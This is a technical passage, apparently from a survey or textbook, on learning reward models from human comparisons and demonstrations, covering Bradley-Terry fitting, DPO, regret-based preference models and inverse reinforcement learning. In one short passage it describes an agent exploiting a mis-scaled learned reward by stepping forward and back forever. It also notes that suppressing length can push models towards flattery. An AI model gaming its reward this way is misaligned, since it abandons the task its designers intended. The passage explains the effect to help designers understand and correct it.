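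There is less evidence about how an answer's confidence affects people's judgements. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines assertiveness bias as favouring answers stated with strong confidence over hedged ones, but it studies AI judges, not people. Asking people to judge the same answer with and without hedges would be a fair test, provided the hedges carried no information.

Designers have several ways to limit these biases:

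- **Instructions.** NVIDIA told its annotators to judge substance. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9 per cent of their written reasons mentioned style and 1.4 per cent mentioned factors related to flattery, which the paper takes as a sign that the guidance worked. But people can't report an influence they haven't noticed.
- **Matched lengths.** *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* excludes pairs in which the rejected answer is more than twice as long as the chosen one when it tests for other biases. Matching can go too far in training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which balancing lengths lowered accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. It also warns that suppressing length can push a model towards flattery and confident wording.
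- **Counterexamples.** Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the losing answer had been rewritten to show the unwanted feature. Disagreement between reward models and people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent on average, but rose slightly for lists and flattery.
- **A bias term for each annotator.** Ferrara and colleagues add a number to the Bradley-Terry model for how much each annotator favours a chosen attribute, so that this part of a vote doesn't count as quality.

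More votes can't fully determine the bias term. Suppose every annotator chooses as if length were worth one point. A reward model that gives one point for length and assumes unbiased annotators predicts the same votes as one that gives nothing for length and assumes every annotator is biased by one point. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes determine how annotators differ from one another but not the bias they share. The designer therefore has to decide how much of the preference for length is legitimate.

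By default, their method leaves the shared preference out of the policy. They tested it with a technique that tunes a language model directly on comparisons. In the smaller of their two main models, ordinary tuning on MultiPref lengthened answers from 289 to 384 tokens (word fragments), and the correction removed about half of that increase. Tuning hardly changed the rate of Markdown, even though annotators favoured it as strongly as length, so a designer can't tell from a bias measured in the labels how much of it will reach the policy.

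### Choosing the question that settles most

The pairs so far were sampled at random. In active querying, a program instead keeps a probability for each candidate reward and selects the question with the highest information gain (the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward).

Suppose a robot has to carry coffee past a person. Under one candidate reward, keeping a distance matters most; under the other, taking a short route does. Both are equally likely at first, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. The program can ask either of two questions:

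| Question | Chance of choosing the first path if distance matters | Chance of choosing it if speed matters | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical paths | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| A wide path, or a short one close to the person | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

The program can't predict the answer to either question, so a rule that looked for unpredictable answers would rate them equally. But the first answer is unpredictable only because the person has no reason to prefer either path. For the second question, the program could confidently predict the answer if it knew which candidate was right, because each one implies a different choice. If the person picks the wide path, the probability that distance matters rises from 50 to 90 per cent and the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. If they pick the short path, the probability falls to 10 per cent and the uncertainty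 drops by the same amount. Answers from a less reliable person are less informative. Halving the rationality coefficient β lowers the 90 per cent to 75 per cent and cuts the gain from 0.53 to 0.19 bits.

Real problems have too many candidate rewards to list, so the program works with a random sample of them, chooses the best available pair to ask about, updates the probabilities after the answer and repeats. It often starts from demonstrations, which can be misleading. Someone steering a robot arm around a laptop may forget to keep the arm away from a bystander, and the program then starts by giving high probability to rewards that ignore the bystander. Its first questions go towards correcting those probabilities.

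In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) focus the questions on neglected features, meaning those that the demonstrator conveyed poorly. An earlier method of theirs flags these features using statistical patterns in the demonstrations, and a language model identifies features irrelevant to the task. The program keeps what it inferred about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Nearly all of its uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the ordinary information-gain rule selects paths that differ in them. Before each question, the program can also name the feature whose weight is uncertain and ask the person to focus on it.

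Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil past a stove or coffee past a laptop, using ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features. They scored each method by the true reward of the paths it ranked highest. Over all 20 combinations, their method beat standard active querying by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in a stove setup where the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Explanations helped early on, but results later declined when only one feature was neglected. People who attend to a single feature don't show how to weigh it against the others.

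Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task, with and without the new starting point and with and without explanations. After ten questions, each change had significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, although participants showed no significant preference for them. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest. The researchers gave the program the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether the program can find them itself. Participants also worked towards a reward that the researchers had described to them, not one of their own.

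### Curating 40 million pairs

Language-model developers can similarly direct people's effort towards the pairs that a reward model gets wrong. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* with 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million.

In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, people checked a small set under a strict protocol. They had to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final judgement themselves. Language models labelled a larger set, guided by similar examples that people had already judged. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the larger set and tested it on the set people had checked. They then added similar pairs for labelling, up to eight for each pair the model got wrong and four for a pair it got right with 60 per cent confidence. They repeated this cycle eight times.

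The second stage involved no people. Liu and colleagues trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs, then used it with the first reward model and the language models to filter tens of millions more pairs. They did not relabel pairs whose original label matched the first reward model's prediction, so an error shared by the label and the reward models could survive.

In tests on an early version with 16 million pairs, more data helped only when it was curated. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting reward model. Adding more curated pairs kept improving it, and reversing the labels that curation had identified as wrong improved it further. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8 per cent of the total, scored higher on reward-model benchmarks than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

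In a smaller experiment on the first cycle, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Filtering also shrank the training set, so extra data can't explain the gain. The size of the gain depended on how people worked. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, those who also received notes on what a good answer needed added 1.1, and those who followed the full protocol with search and other tools added 3.2. The three groups of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain may be noise. The 3.2-point gain is much too large to be noise, and it suggests that giving annotators the means to check an answer can matter more than collecting more unaided opinions.

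## Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The judgements give the designer a list of pairs of attempts, each marked with the winner. Most reward models learn from these pairs using the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952.

### From a choice to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a positive strength, and an answer's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. An answer of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 three times in four. Taking the strength to be the exponential of a score r keeps it positive and gives

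P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and A should win with probability 0.69. We can also invert the formula to get the gap from a win rate. A win rate of 75 per cent implies a gap of log 3, or 1.10, and 90 per cent implies a gap of 2.20.

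Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign turns this product into a sum to be minimised:

loss = − Σ log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

In the example, the pair adds −log 0.69 = 0.37 to the loss if A won and −log 0.31 = 1.17 if B won. Suppose four people judge this pair and three choose A. The loss is then lowest when the gap between the scores is 1.10, which gives A a predicted 75 per cent chance of winning. If all four choose A, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so the scores can keep moving apart until the designer stops training or penalises large scores.

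Training on a pair raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's with a force of 1 − σ(r_winner − r_loser). This force is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 when the model confidently ranks the pair opposite to its label. Some of these disagreements are the model's mistakes and others are labeling errors, so a few bad labels can have a large influence on training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) incorrectly describes the force as largest when the two scores are similar.

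Adding 5 to both scores gives 6.2 and 5.4. The gap is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss don't change. A score therefore shows whether one answer is better than another, but not whether either is good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) objects that this leaves no trustworthy threshold for accepting an answer. People compare only answers to the same prompt, so the added constant can differ between prompts, and a 3 for a recipe can't be compared with a 2 for a legal opinion. The unknown constant does no harm when a language model only has to choose among answers to one prompt, but it can seriously harm an agent that decides when a task ends.

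### A network with one output

The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a different last layer. The original last layer turns the network's internal representation of the text into a probability for every possible next token. The designer replaces it with a linear layer that outputs a single number, and uses the number produced at the end of the answer, when the network has processed all of it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, these models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally perform better on unfamiliar text.

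Training repeats three steps:

1. The network scores the prompt with the winning answer, then the same prompt with the losing answer.
2. The gap between the two scores gives the loss.
3. The training program adjusts the network's weights to raise the winner's score relative to the loser's.

Because the trained model scores each answer separately, it can rank 100 answers in 100 passes. A model that compares answers two at a time would need 4,950 passes to cover every pair. Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict keep the original last layer, and a later section covers them. For a robot, the network scores each state and action, and the loss uses the sum of these scores over a clip.

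### Ties and degrees of preference

Annotators often call two answers equal, or one only slightly better. A tie is evidence that the two scores should be close, though HelpSteer3 left tied pairs out of training. The easiest way to use a tie is to count it as half a win for each answer. The loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) extends this to degrees of preference. If "slightly better" means that 70 per cent of people would choose the answer, the pair counts as 0.7 of a win and 0.3 of a loss, and the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is 0.85. The method assumes that these percentages are right on average, so the paper advises including them in the annotators' instructions. Without such instructions the assumption is doubtful, since annotators from different vendors used NVIDIA's scale differently.

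Other models give ties a separate probability. *EmoPrefer* (2025), which ranks language models, adds a constant to the sum of the two strengths and sets the probability of a tie to the constant divided by this total. With a constant of 1, two competitors of strength 1 tie a third of the time, but two of strength 10 tie only 1 time in 21. Adding the same amount to every score would therefore change the predictions, which makes this method awkward for a reward model.

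One way to avoid the problem is to multiply the opponent's strength by a constant k greater than 1 and give ties the remaining probability. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses k = 5 in a reward model for generated video. At that value, a pair with equal scores has a two-in-three chance of a tie, and a gap of 3 lowers the chance to about one in five. *Reward Lightning* reports that the plain Bradley-Terry model often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps, while the version with ties keeps those gaps near zero. The gaps matter because the policy trains on the size of the scores as well as their order.

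A designer can also require a wider score gap for clearer preferences by subtracting a margin m from the gap inside the loss. With m = 1, a pair whose winner leads by 0.8 has a loss of 0.80 instead of 0.37, so training pushes the scores further apart. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues for varying the margin between pairs in role-play dialogue, where some answers are far better than the alternative and others only slightly better.

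*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. Suppose answer A is equally likely to deserve a 7 or a 9, and answer B a 6 or an 8. A beats B unless A is a 7 and B an 8, so its chance of winning is 75 per cent. A wide spread of ratings indicates uncertainty, and two separate peaks can represent annotators who disagree. The plain Bradley-Terry model can't express either, because it effectively gives every answer's quality the same random spread around its score. The paper also uses labels of good, normal or bad to tie ranges of the scale to absolute quality, which gives the designer the missing threshold.

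The evidence that this improves accuracy is mixed. Without those quality labels, the 32-billion-parameter version averaged 68.5 on three benchmarks, compared with 64.3 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. But the Bradley-Terry model scored higher on two of the three, so the other model's higher average comes entirely from a large lead on the third. The two models also came from different developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

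### Fitting ratings or fitting differences

When people or programs have rated answers with numbers, the designer can use a pointwise loss, which fits each rating directly, or a pairwise loss, which fits only the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt. A model that predicts every rating perfectly also predicts every difference, and *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the pointwise squared error also lowers an upper bound on how often the model puts pairs in the wrong order. Small errors can still reverse close pairs. If two answers deserve 0.50 and 0.45, a model that predicts 0.47 and 0.48 ranks them wrongly, even though each prediction is off by only 0.03.

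Pairwise training did better than pointwise training in some work on mathematical reasoning and speech quality, but neither loss was consistently better in the 2017 Atari experiments. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain these conflicting results by splitting each rating into a part that depends on the answer and a part that depends only on the prompt. For example, a rater might give two answers about a recipe 8 and 6, and two answers about a difficult proof 4 and 2. The better answer leads by 2 both times, but a model trained with a pointwise loss also has to fit the higher ratings for the recipe. If the model can't represent this difference between prompts, it distorts its scores for the answers to compensate. With a pairwise loss, the difference between prompts cancels out.

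Lee and colleagues prove error bounds that include this distortion for the pointwise loss but not for the pairwise loss. However, pairwise fitting discards the absolute level of the ratings. If the sampled answers to each prompt rarely differ in what matters, their differences contain little information and the fitted scores become less precise. In simulations with no prompt effect, the pointwise loss led to better actions in every run where such differences were present but rare. As the prompt effect grew, the pairwise loss came to perform better.

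Lee and colleagues also tested both losses on language-model answers to 1,000 prompts, treating the scores of existing reward models as the true reward. With at least 64 rated answers per prompt, the pairwise loss chose significantly better answers for all three reward models that supplied the ratings, but few datasets have that many ratings per prompt. At 512 answers, it reduced the reward lost through bad choices by 10 to 24 per cent. The scorers were linear, and the theory covers squared differences, leaving the Bradley-Terry loss to future work. The results therefore support preferring a pairwise loss only when ratings differ between prompts for reasons unrelated to the answers and each prompt has answers that clearly differ in quality.

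### Scores for single reasoning steps

A score for a whole answer doesn't show where a long calculation went wrong, and it may reward a correct result that came from faulty reasoning. A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model, scores each step instead. People can label the steps, or a program can estimate each step's value by completing the solution many times from that step. If 8 of 10 attempts succeed when continued from step one but only 2 of 10 succeed from step two, step two probably contains the error.

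These estimates depend on the model that completes the solutions, since a stronger one might recover from the bad step. Guan and colleagues (2025), whose work Lee and colleagues cite, paired steps of high and low estimated value and trained on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. This led to more correct answers in mathematics than fitting the values directly, and Lee and colleagues found the same advantage in a small test. Step-level scores are most useful for long solutions in which one error ruins the result. They are less natural for an essay or a joke, where it's hard to say what a step is or whether it was correct.

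### Direct preference optimisation

In the methods above, the designer fits a reward model and then trains a policy on its scores. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does both at once. Ferrara and colleagues modified this technique to correct for annotators' biases.

It starts from the usual objective for training a language model on a reward. The policy π should earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference policy π_ref, which is the model before this training. For a prompt x and answer y, the objective to maximise is

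E[ r(x, y) − λ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where the average is over answers from π. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, and λ sets its price. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of every answer by an exponential of its reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

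r(x, y) = λ log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + λ log Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer, but Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it adds the same constant to both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Putting the remaining term into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves only the probabilities of the two answers under the policy and the reference policy, so the designer can train the policy directly on the comparisons. Zhao (2026) also presents the method as a consequence of this control problem in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning.

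Suppose λ = 0.1 and training has made the winning answer four times as likely as it was under the reference policy and the losing answer half as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.14 and −0.07, so the predicted chance of a win is only 0.55. The gap of 0.8 in the first example would require the ratio of the two probabilities to grow almost 3,000-fold. If that growth came entirely from a winning answer of 100 tokens, each token would need to become only about 8 per cent more likely.

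The method removes the need to train a separate reward model, but it still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and still learns from labels that contain errors. In its basic form, it also learns only from the pairs in the dataset, whereas a reward model can score new answers as the policy changes. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, the loss can fall while both become less likely, as long as the losing one falls further. The probability then shifts to other answers, which perhaps nobody has judged. The designer also can't run the diagnostic check from the first section, because it needs a separate reward model.

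### What people compare

A comparison between clips of behaviour needs one more assumption, about which property of a clip people judge. Christiano and colleagues, like most later researchers, assumed that people compare the partial return, meaning the sum of the rewards within each clip:

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ( sum of rewards in clip 1 − sum of rewards in clip 2 )

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available decisions. They call this shortfall the clip's regret. Let V(s) be the highest return that an agent can expect from state s onwards. If actions have certain outcomes, then

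regret = V(start) − ( sum of rewards in the clip + V(end) )

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ( regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1 )

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal five steps away. In the first clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The first clip ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

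Knox and colleagues also describe two driving clips. The first shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before it crashes, while the second shows a car that scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no penalty.

When chance affects the outcome, the regret model scores a clip by its decisions, not their results. At each step it computes the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then acting optimally. The advantage is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, and a clip's regret is the negative sum of its advantages. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high partial return, but it still has positive regret if not buying the ticket had a higher expected return.

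To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game in which a van crosses a grid of roads. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50 dollars and ended the game, and each move usually cost 1 or 2 dollars. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses mean that the partial-return model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 54 per cent, and the regret model 57 per cent. The regret model is clearly better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

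People's choices also depended on where a clip started and ended, even when the difference in partial return was held constant, which the partial-return model can't explain. With about 180 or more preferences, both models always led to near-optimal policies. With about 20 to 90, the regret model succeeded more often. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the clips specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those clips, the partial-return model performed worse than a policy that moved at random.

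The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best decision, which is less plausible for a surgical robot than for a van on a small map. It is also harder to fit, because V depends on the reward being learned, so every change to the reward changes what counts as the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues used an approximation that needs a set of policies prepared in advance.

### When the fitted function is not a reward

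If people judge by regret but the designer assumes they judge by partial return, the function that best explains their choices is the advantage, which the designer mistakenly uses as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies the consequences, which are milder than one might expect.

With a perfect fit, the mistake leaves the best behaviour unchanged. In every state, the best action has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative advantage, so an agent that maximises the sum of advantages still chooses the best actions. Using the advantage as the reward is equivalent to the safe kind of reward shaping from the first section, with V as the potential. It can also speed up learning, because each action's score already includes its long-term effect. This may explain why the partial-return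 assumption has worked so well in practice.

An imperfect fit is riskier, because comparisons of clips of equal length don't determine the constant added to every step's score. In the example with the goal five steps away, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away from it has an advantage of −2. If the fitted values are all 1.5 too high, these steps score 1.5 and −0.5. An agent that treats these scores as rewards gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, so it does this forever, like the boat in the lagoon. A constant that is too low makes an agent end a task that it should continue.

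In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared agents that used the fitted function as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest fitted value. The two performed differently in 75 runs. The researchers had predicted which would do better based on whether an agent could gain by going round in a loop, and they were right in 73 of the 75. Adding zero-reward steps to the training clips after the end of the task brought the constant closer to its proper value but didn't fully correct it.

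Taking the highest-valued action avoids the problem, since adding the same constant to every action's value doesn't change which is highest. TAMER's agents chose their actions in a similar way. But an advantage depends on the environment as well as the goal. If a road closes, the best route changes and the old advantages may be wrong, while a reward for reaching the destination still applies.

Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next answer and ignore the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but correct if it is an advantage, because an advantage already accounts for later turns. The training program is identical under both interpretations. The advantage interpretation is more coherent, but it requires that annotators judged how each answer would affect the rest of the conversation,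 and experiments in the delivery game can't test whether they do.

### Changing the question to suit the model

Designers can also try to make people judge the way the fitting method assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, taught people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgements of partial return they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for regret "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

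| Change | Intended model | Choices closer to the model? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | No | Yes |
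| New question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the number had a clear effect, but the designer must already know the true reward to do it. Training and rewording are practical, though each group had only nine or ten people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also judged the learned rewards by comparing curves, without a statistical test. They suspect that training for regret didn't carry over to a different game because people found the calculation tiring. Even without training, people in that game followed the regret model more closely than trained people followed the partial-return model.

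Choices that fit the assumed model better don't always produce a better reward. The group that learned to judge partial return made choices that fitted the model better than the control group's, but the reward learned from those choices was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to information that comparisons of partial return leave out, however carefully people make them.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people take good and bad luck into account. Instead, it shifted their choices significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. The question about decision-making had no clear effect in that version. A designer who rewords a question therefore needs to check how people respond to it in the designer's own task.

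Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that future researchers could ask people about both outcomes and decisions, and keep the answers in separate datasets. Answers about outcomes would show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while answers about decisions would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

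## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

A demonstration shows what someone did but not what they thought of the alternatives. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is good. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of driving, which both could do competently even though they did not believe they could write down the reward for it.

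### Choosing among the rewards that fit

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. More demonstrations don't rule it out. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. The designer therefore needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations.

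Margin methods look for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. A zero reward gives a margin of zero, so it loses to any reward with a positive margin. Abbeel and Ng write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as driving in the middle lane or having just hit another car. A policy's return then depends only on the weights and the policy's feature counts, meaning how much of each feature it collects on average, with later amounts discounted. Their algorithm has three steps:

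1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. The algorithm limits the size of the weights, since doubling them would otherwise double the margin.
3. Stop if the margin is small enough. If not, train the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some random mixture of the listed policies has nearly the same feature counts as the demonstrator, so it earns nearly the same return whatever the true weights are. This method, called feature matching, does not need to recover the demonstrator's reward. If the features leave out part of what the demonstrator wants, the possible shortfall in return grows with the size of the missing part.

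In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) look for a single reward under which the best plan reproduces the demonstrated behaviour. They scale the margin so that the demonstrated path must outscore a very different path by more than it outscores a near copy, as Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006) explain in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out that this works less well when the demonstrator is inconsistent. If someone takes three different routes to work, the only rewards that make all three optimal value them equally, so none beats the others.

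Bayesian methods keep all the candidate rewards and give each one a probability. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) starts with a prior, which might favour rewards that are close to zero in most states. It assumes that a person picks an action with probability proportional to exp(α · Q), where α plays the same role as the rationality coefficient β, and Q is the expected return from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. The method multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the observed actions under that candidate. A zero reward soon becomes unlikely, because a person with that reward would choose at random and show no consistent pattern.

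A designer who needs one reward can take the average of the candidates. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the average to the most probable candidate because the probability often peaks at several very different rewards. They also prove that the best policy for the average reward has the lowest expected loss across the candidates.

### Maximum entropy and the three routes

Feature matching leaves a choice open too, since many mixtures of behaviour have the same feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the distribution over trajectories that is as even as possible while still matching the demonstrator's counts. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives

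P(trajectory) = exp(R(trajectory)) / Z

where R is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory and Z, the normalising constant, is the sum of exp(R) over every possible trajectory. Jeon and colleagues' formula for feedback gives the same result if β is 1 and the person could have chosen any trajectory.

Suppose a driver takes three routes to work on 70, 20 and 10 per cent of days. Dividing one probability by another removes Z, so the gaps between the rewards are

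R₁ − R₂ = log(0.7 / 0.2) = 1.25

R₁ − R₃ = log(0.7 / 0.1) = 1.95

The first route's reward is 1.25 higher than the second's and 1.95 higher than the third's. As with comparisons, the absolute level stays unknown, and the scale depends on β. Ten typical trips, with seven on the first route, two on the second and one on the third, are already about 19 times as likely under these gaps as under a zero reward.

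This calculation gives each route its own number, which says nothing about a fourth route. Ziebart and colleagues fit weights on features instead. Suppose the routes have 1, 2 and 4 turns and turns are the only feature. The driver averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.5 turns. With a weight of zero, the model gives each route a probability of one third and averages 2.33 turns. The gradient, which shows the training program how to change the weight, is

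gradient = demonstrator's feature count − model's feature count = 1.5 − 2.33 = −0.83

The program therefore lowers the weight and recalculates. It stops at about −0.75 per turn, where the model also averages 1.5 turns. At that weight, the model predicts that the driver takes the three routes 63, 30 and 7 per cent of the time. This is close to the driver's real habits but not the same, because the number of turns can't fully explain the driver's choices.

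Z takes the most computation. With two options at each of 30 junctions, there are more than a billion routes, and the program must recompute the sum over them every time the weights change. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the routes by working backwards from the destination. For each place, the program adds up exp(R) over all the ways of continuing from there, using the sums it has already computed for neighbouring places. A forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each place, which the program uses to compute the model's feature counts. This method is exact only if the outcome of every action is certain. Otherwise, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. A robot arm with continuous joint angles has infinitely many possible positions, so designers estimate Z from sampled trajectories, as Yu and colleagues note.

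Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, but the reward used only 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

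| Method | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Probabilities for single actions | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy's advantage over the single-action method is statistically significant but only one or two percentage points. The methods differ more in the probabilities they assign. Maximum entropy typically gave a driver's actual route about 2.9 times the probability that the single-action method did.

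The single-action method uses the same kind of formula as Ramachandran and Amir. Ziebart and colleagues show that this formula can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three routes are equally good, but two of them share their first road. The formula gives each road at the first junction 50 per cent, because both lead to equally good routes. The two routes that share a road then get 25 per cent each, and the third gets 50. Maximum entropy gives each route a third, because it assigns probabilities to whole routes.

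### Reading the reward from a discriminator

The adversarial version borrows its design from generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces imitations and another tries to tell them from real examples. Here the generator is a policy that produces trajectories, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a trajectory came from the demonstrator. Yu and colleagues give the discriminator's formula as

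D(trajectory) = (exp(R)/Z) / (exp(R)/Z + q)

where q is the generator's own probability of producing the trajectory. The reward R is the part that the discriminator learns.

Suppose the generator takes the first route 50 per cent of the time and the driver takes it 70 per cent. If half the examples come from the driver, the best possible discriminator gives that route a probability of 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) = 0.58 of being the driver's. This is equivalent to odds of 1.4 to 1. Multiplying the odds by the generator's 0.5 gives 0.7, and the logarithm of 0.7 is the route's reward, apart from a constant that all routes share.

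The generator then trains to raise this reward, with a bonus for varied behaviour. Training alternates between the two programs until the generator chooses each route as often as the driver does. D is then 0.5 for every route, but the reward inside its formula still has the gaps of 1.25 and 1.95. This method therefore recovers the same answer as maximum entropy without a separate sum over all trajectories. An ordinary discriminator, without q in its formula, would also end at 0.5 everywhere, but the reward could not be recovered from it.

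Training on whole trajectories is noisy, so in 2017 Justin Fu and colleagues introduced a variant that classifies single actions. Yu and colleagues report that the function it fits converges to the optimal advantage, which is also the function learned from comparisons by regret. The advantage depends on the environment, so a designer who wants a reward for a new environment still has to extract it from the advantage.

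### Copying the behaviour or inferring its reward

The simplest form of imitation learning skips the reward and trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. This needs no planning or practice in the environment, so it usually takes much less computation than inferring a reward. Replaying a recorded path takes even less, but Abbeel and Ng point out that it fails on a highway, where the traffic is different each time. A policy that responds to the current traffic does better, but it can still fail after the kind of change that led Russell to prefer learning a reward.

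Inferring a reward is closer to copying the demonstrations when a language model writes one answer to each prompt. If the reward can be any function of the prompt and answer, the best-fitting maximum-entropy model gives every answer the same probability as a model trained to copy the demonstrated answers, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. Inferring a reward adds something only if the designer restricts its form, for example to a few features, or optimises it further so that the model writes the highest-scoring answer more often than people did.

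An agent that optimises the inferred reward can do better or worse than its demonstrator. An agent that copies the driver takes the three routes 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, while one that optimises the inferred reward takes the first route every day. That is an improvement if the driver chose the other routes by mistake. But *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) assumes that drivers always choose their best route, and that their choices look random only because an observer can't see all their reasons. For example, the driver might take the second route on days when a child needs a lift to school. Under this assumption, the optimising agent takes the wrong route on 30 per cent of days. The paper proves that maximum entropy is a special case of its model, so we can't tell from a good fit to the route frequencies which explanation is right.

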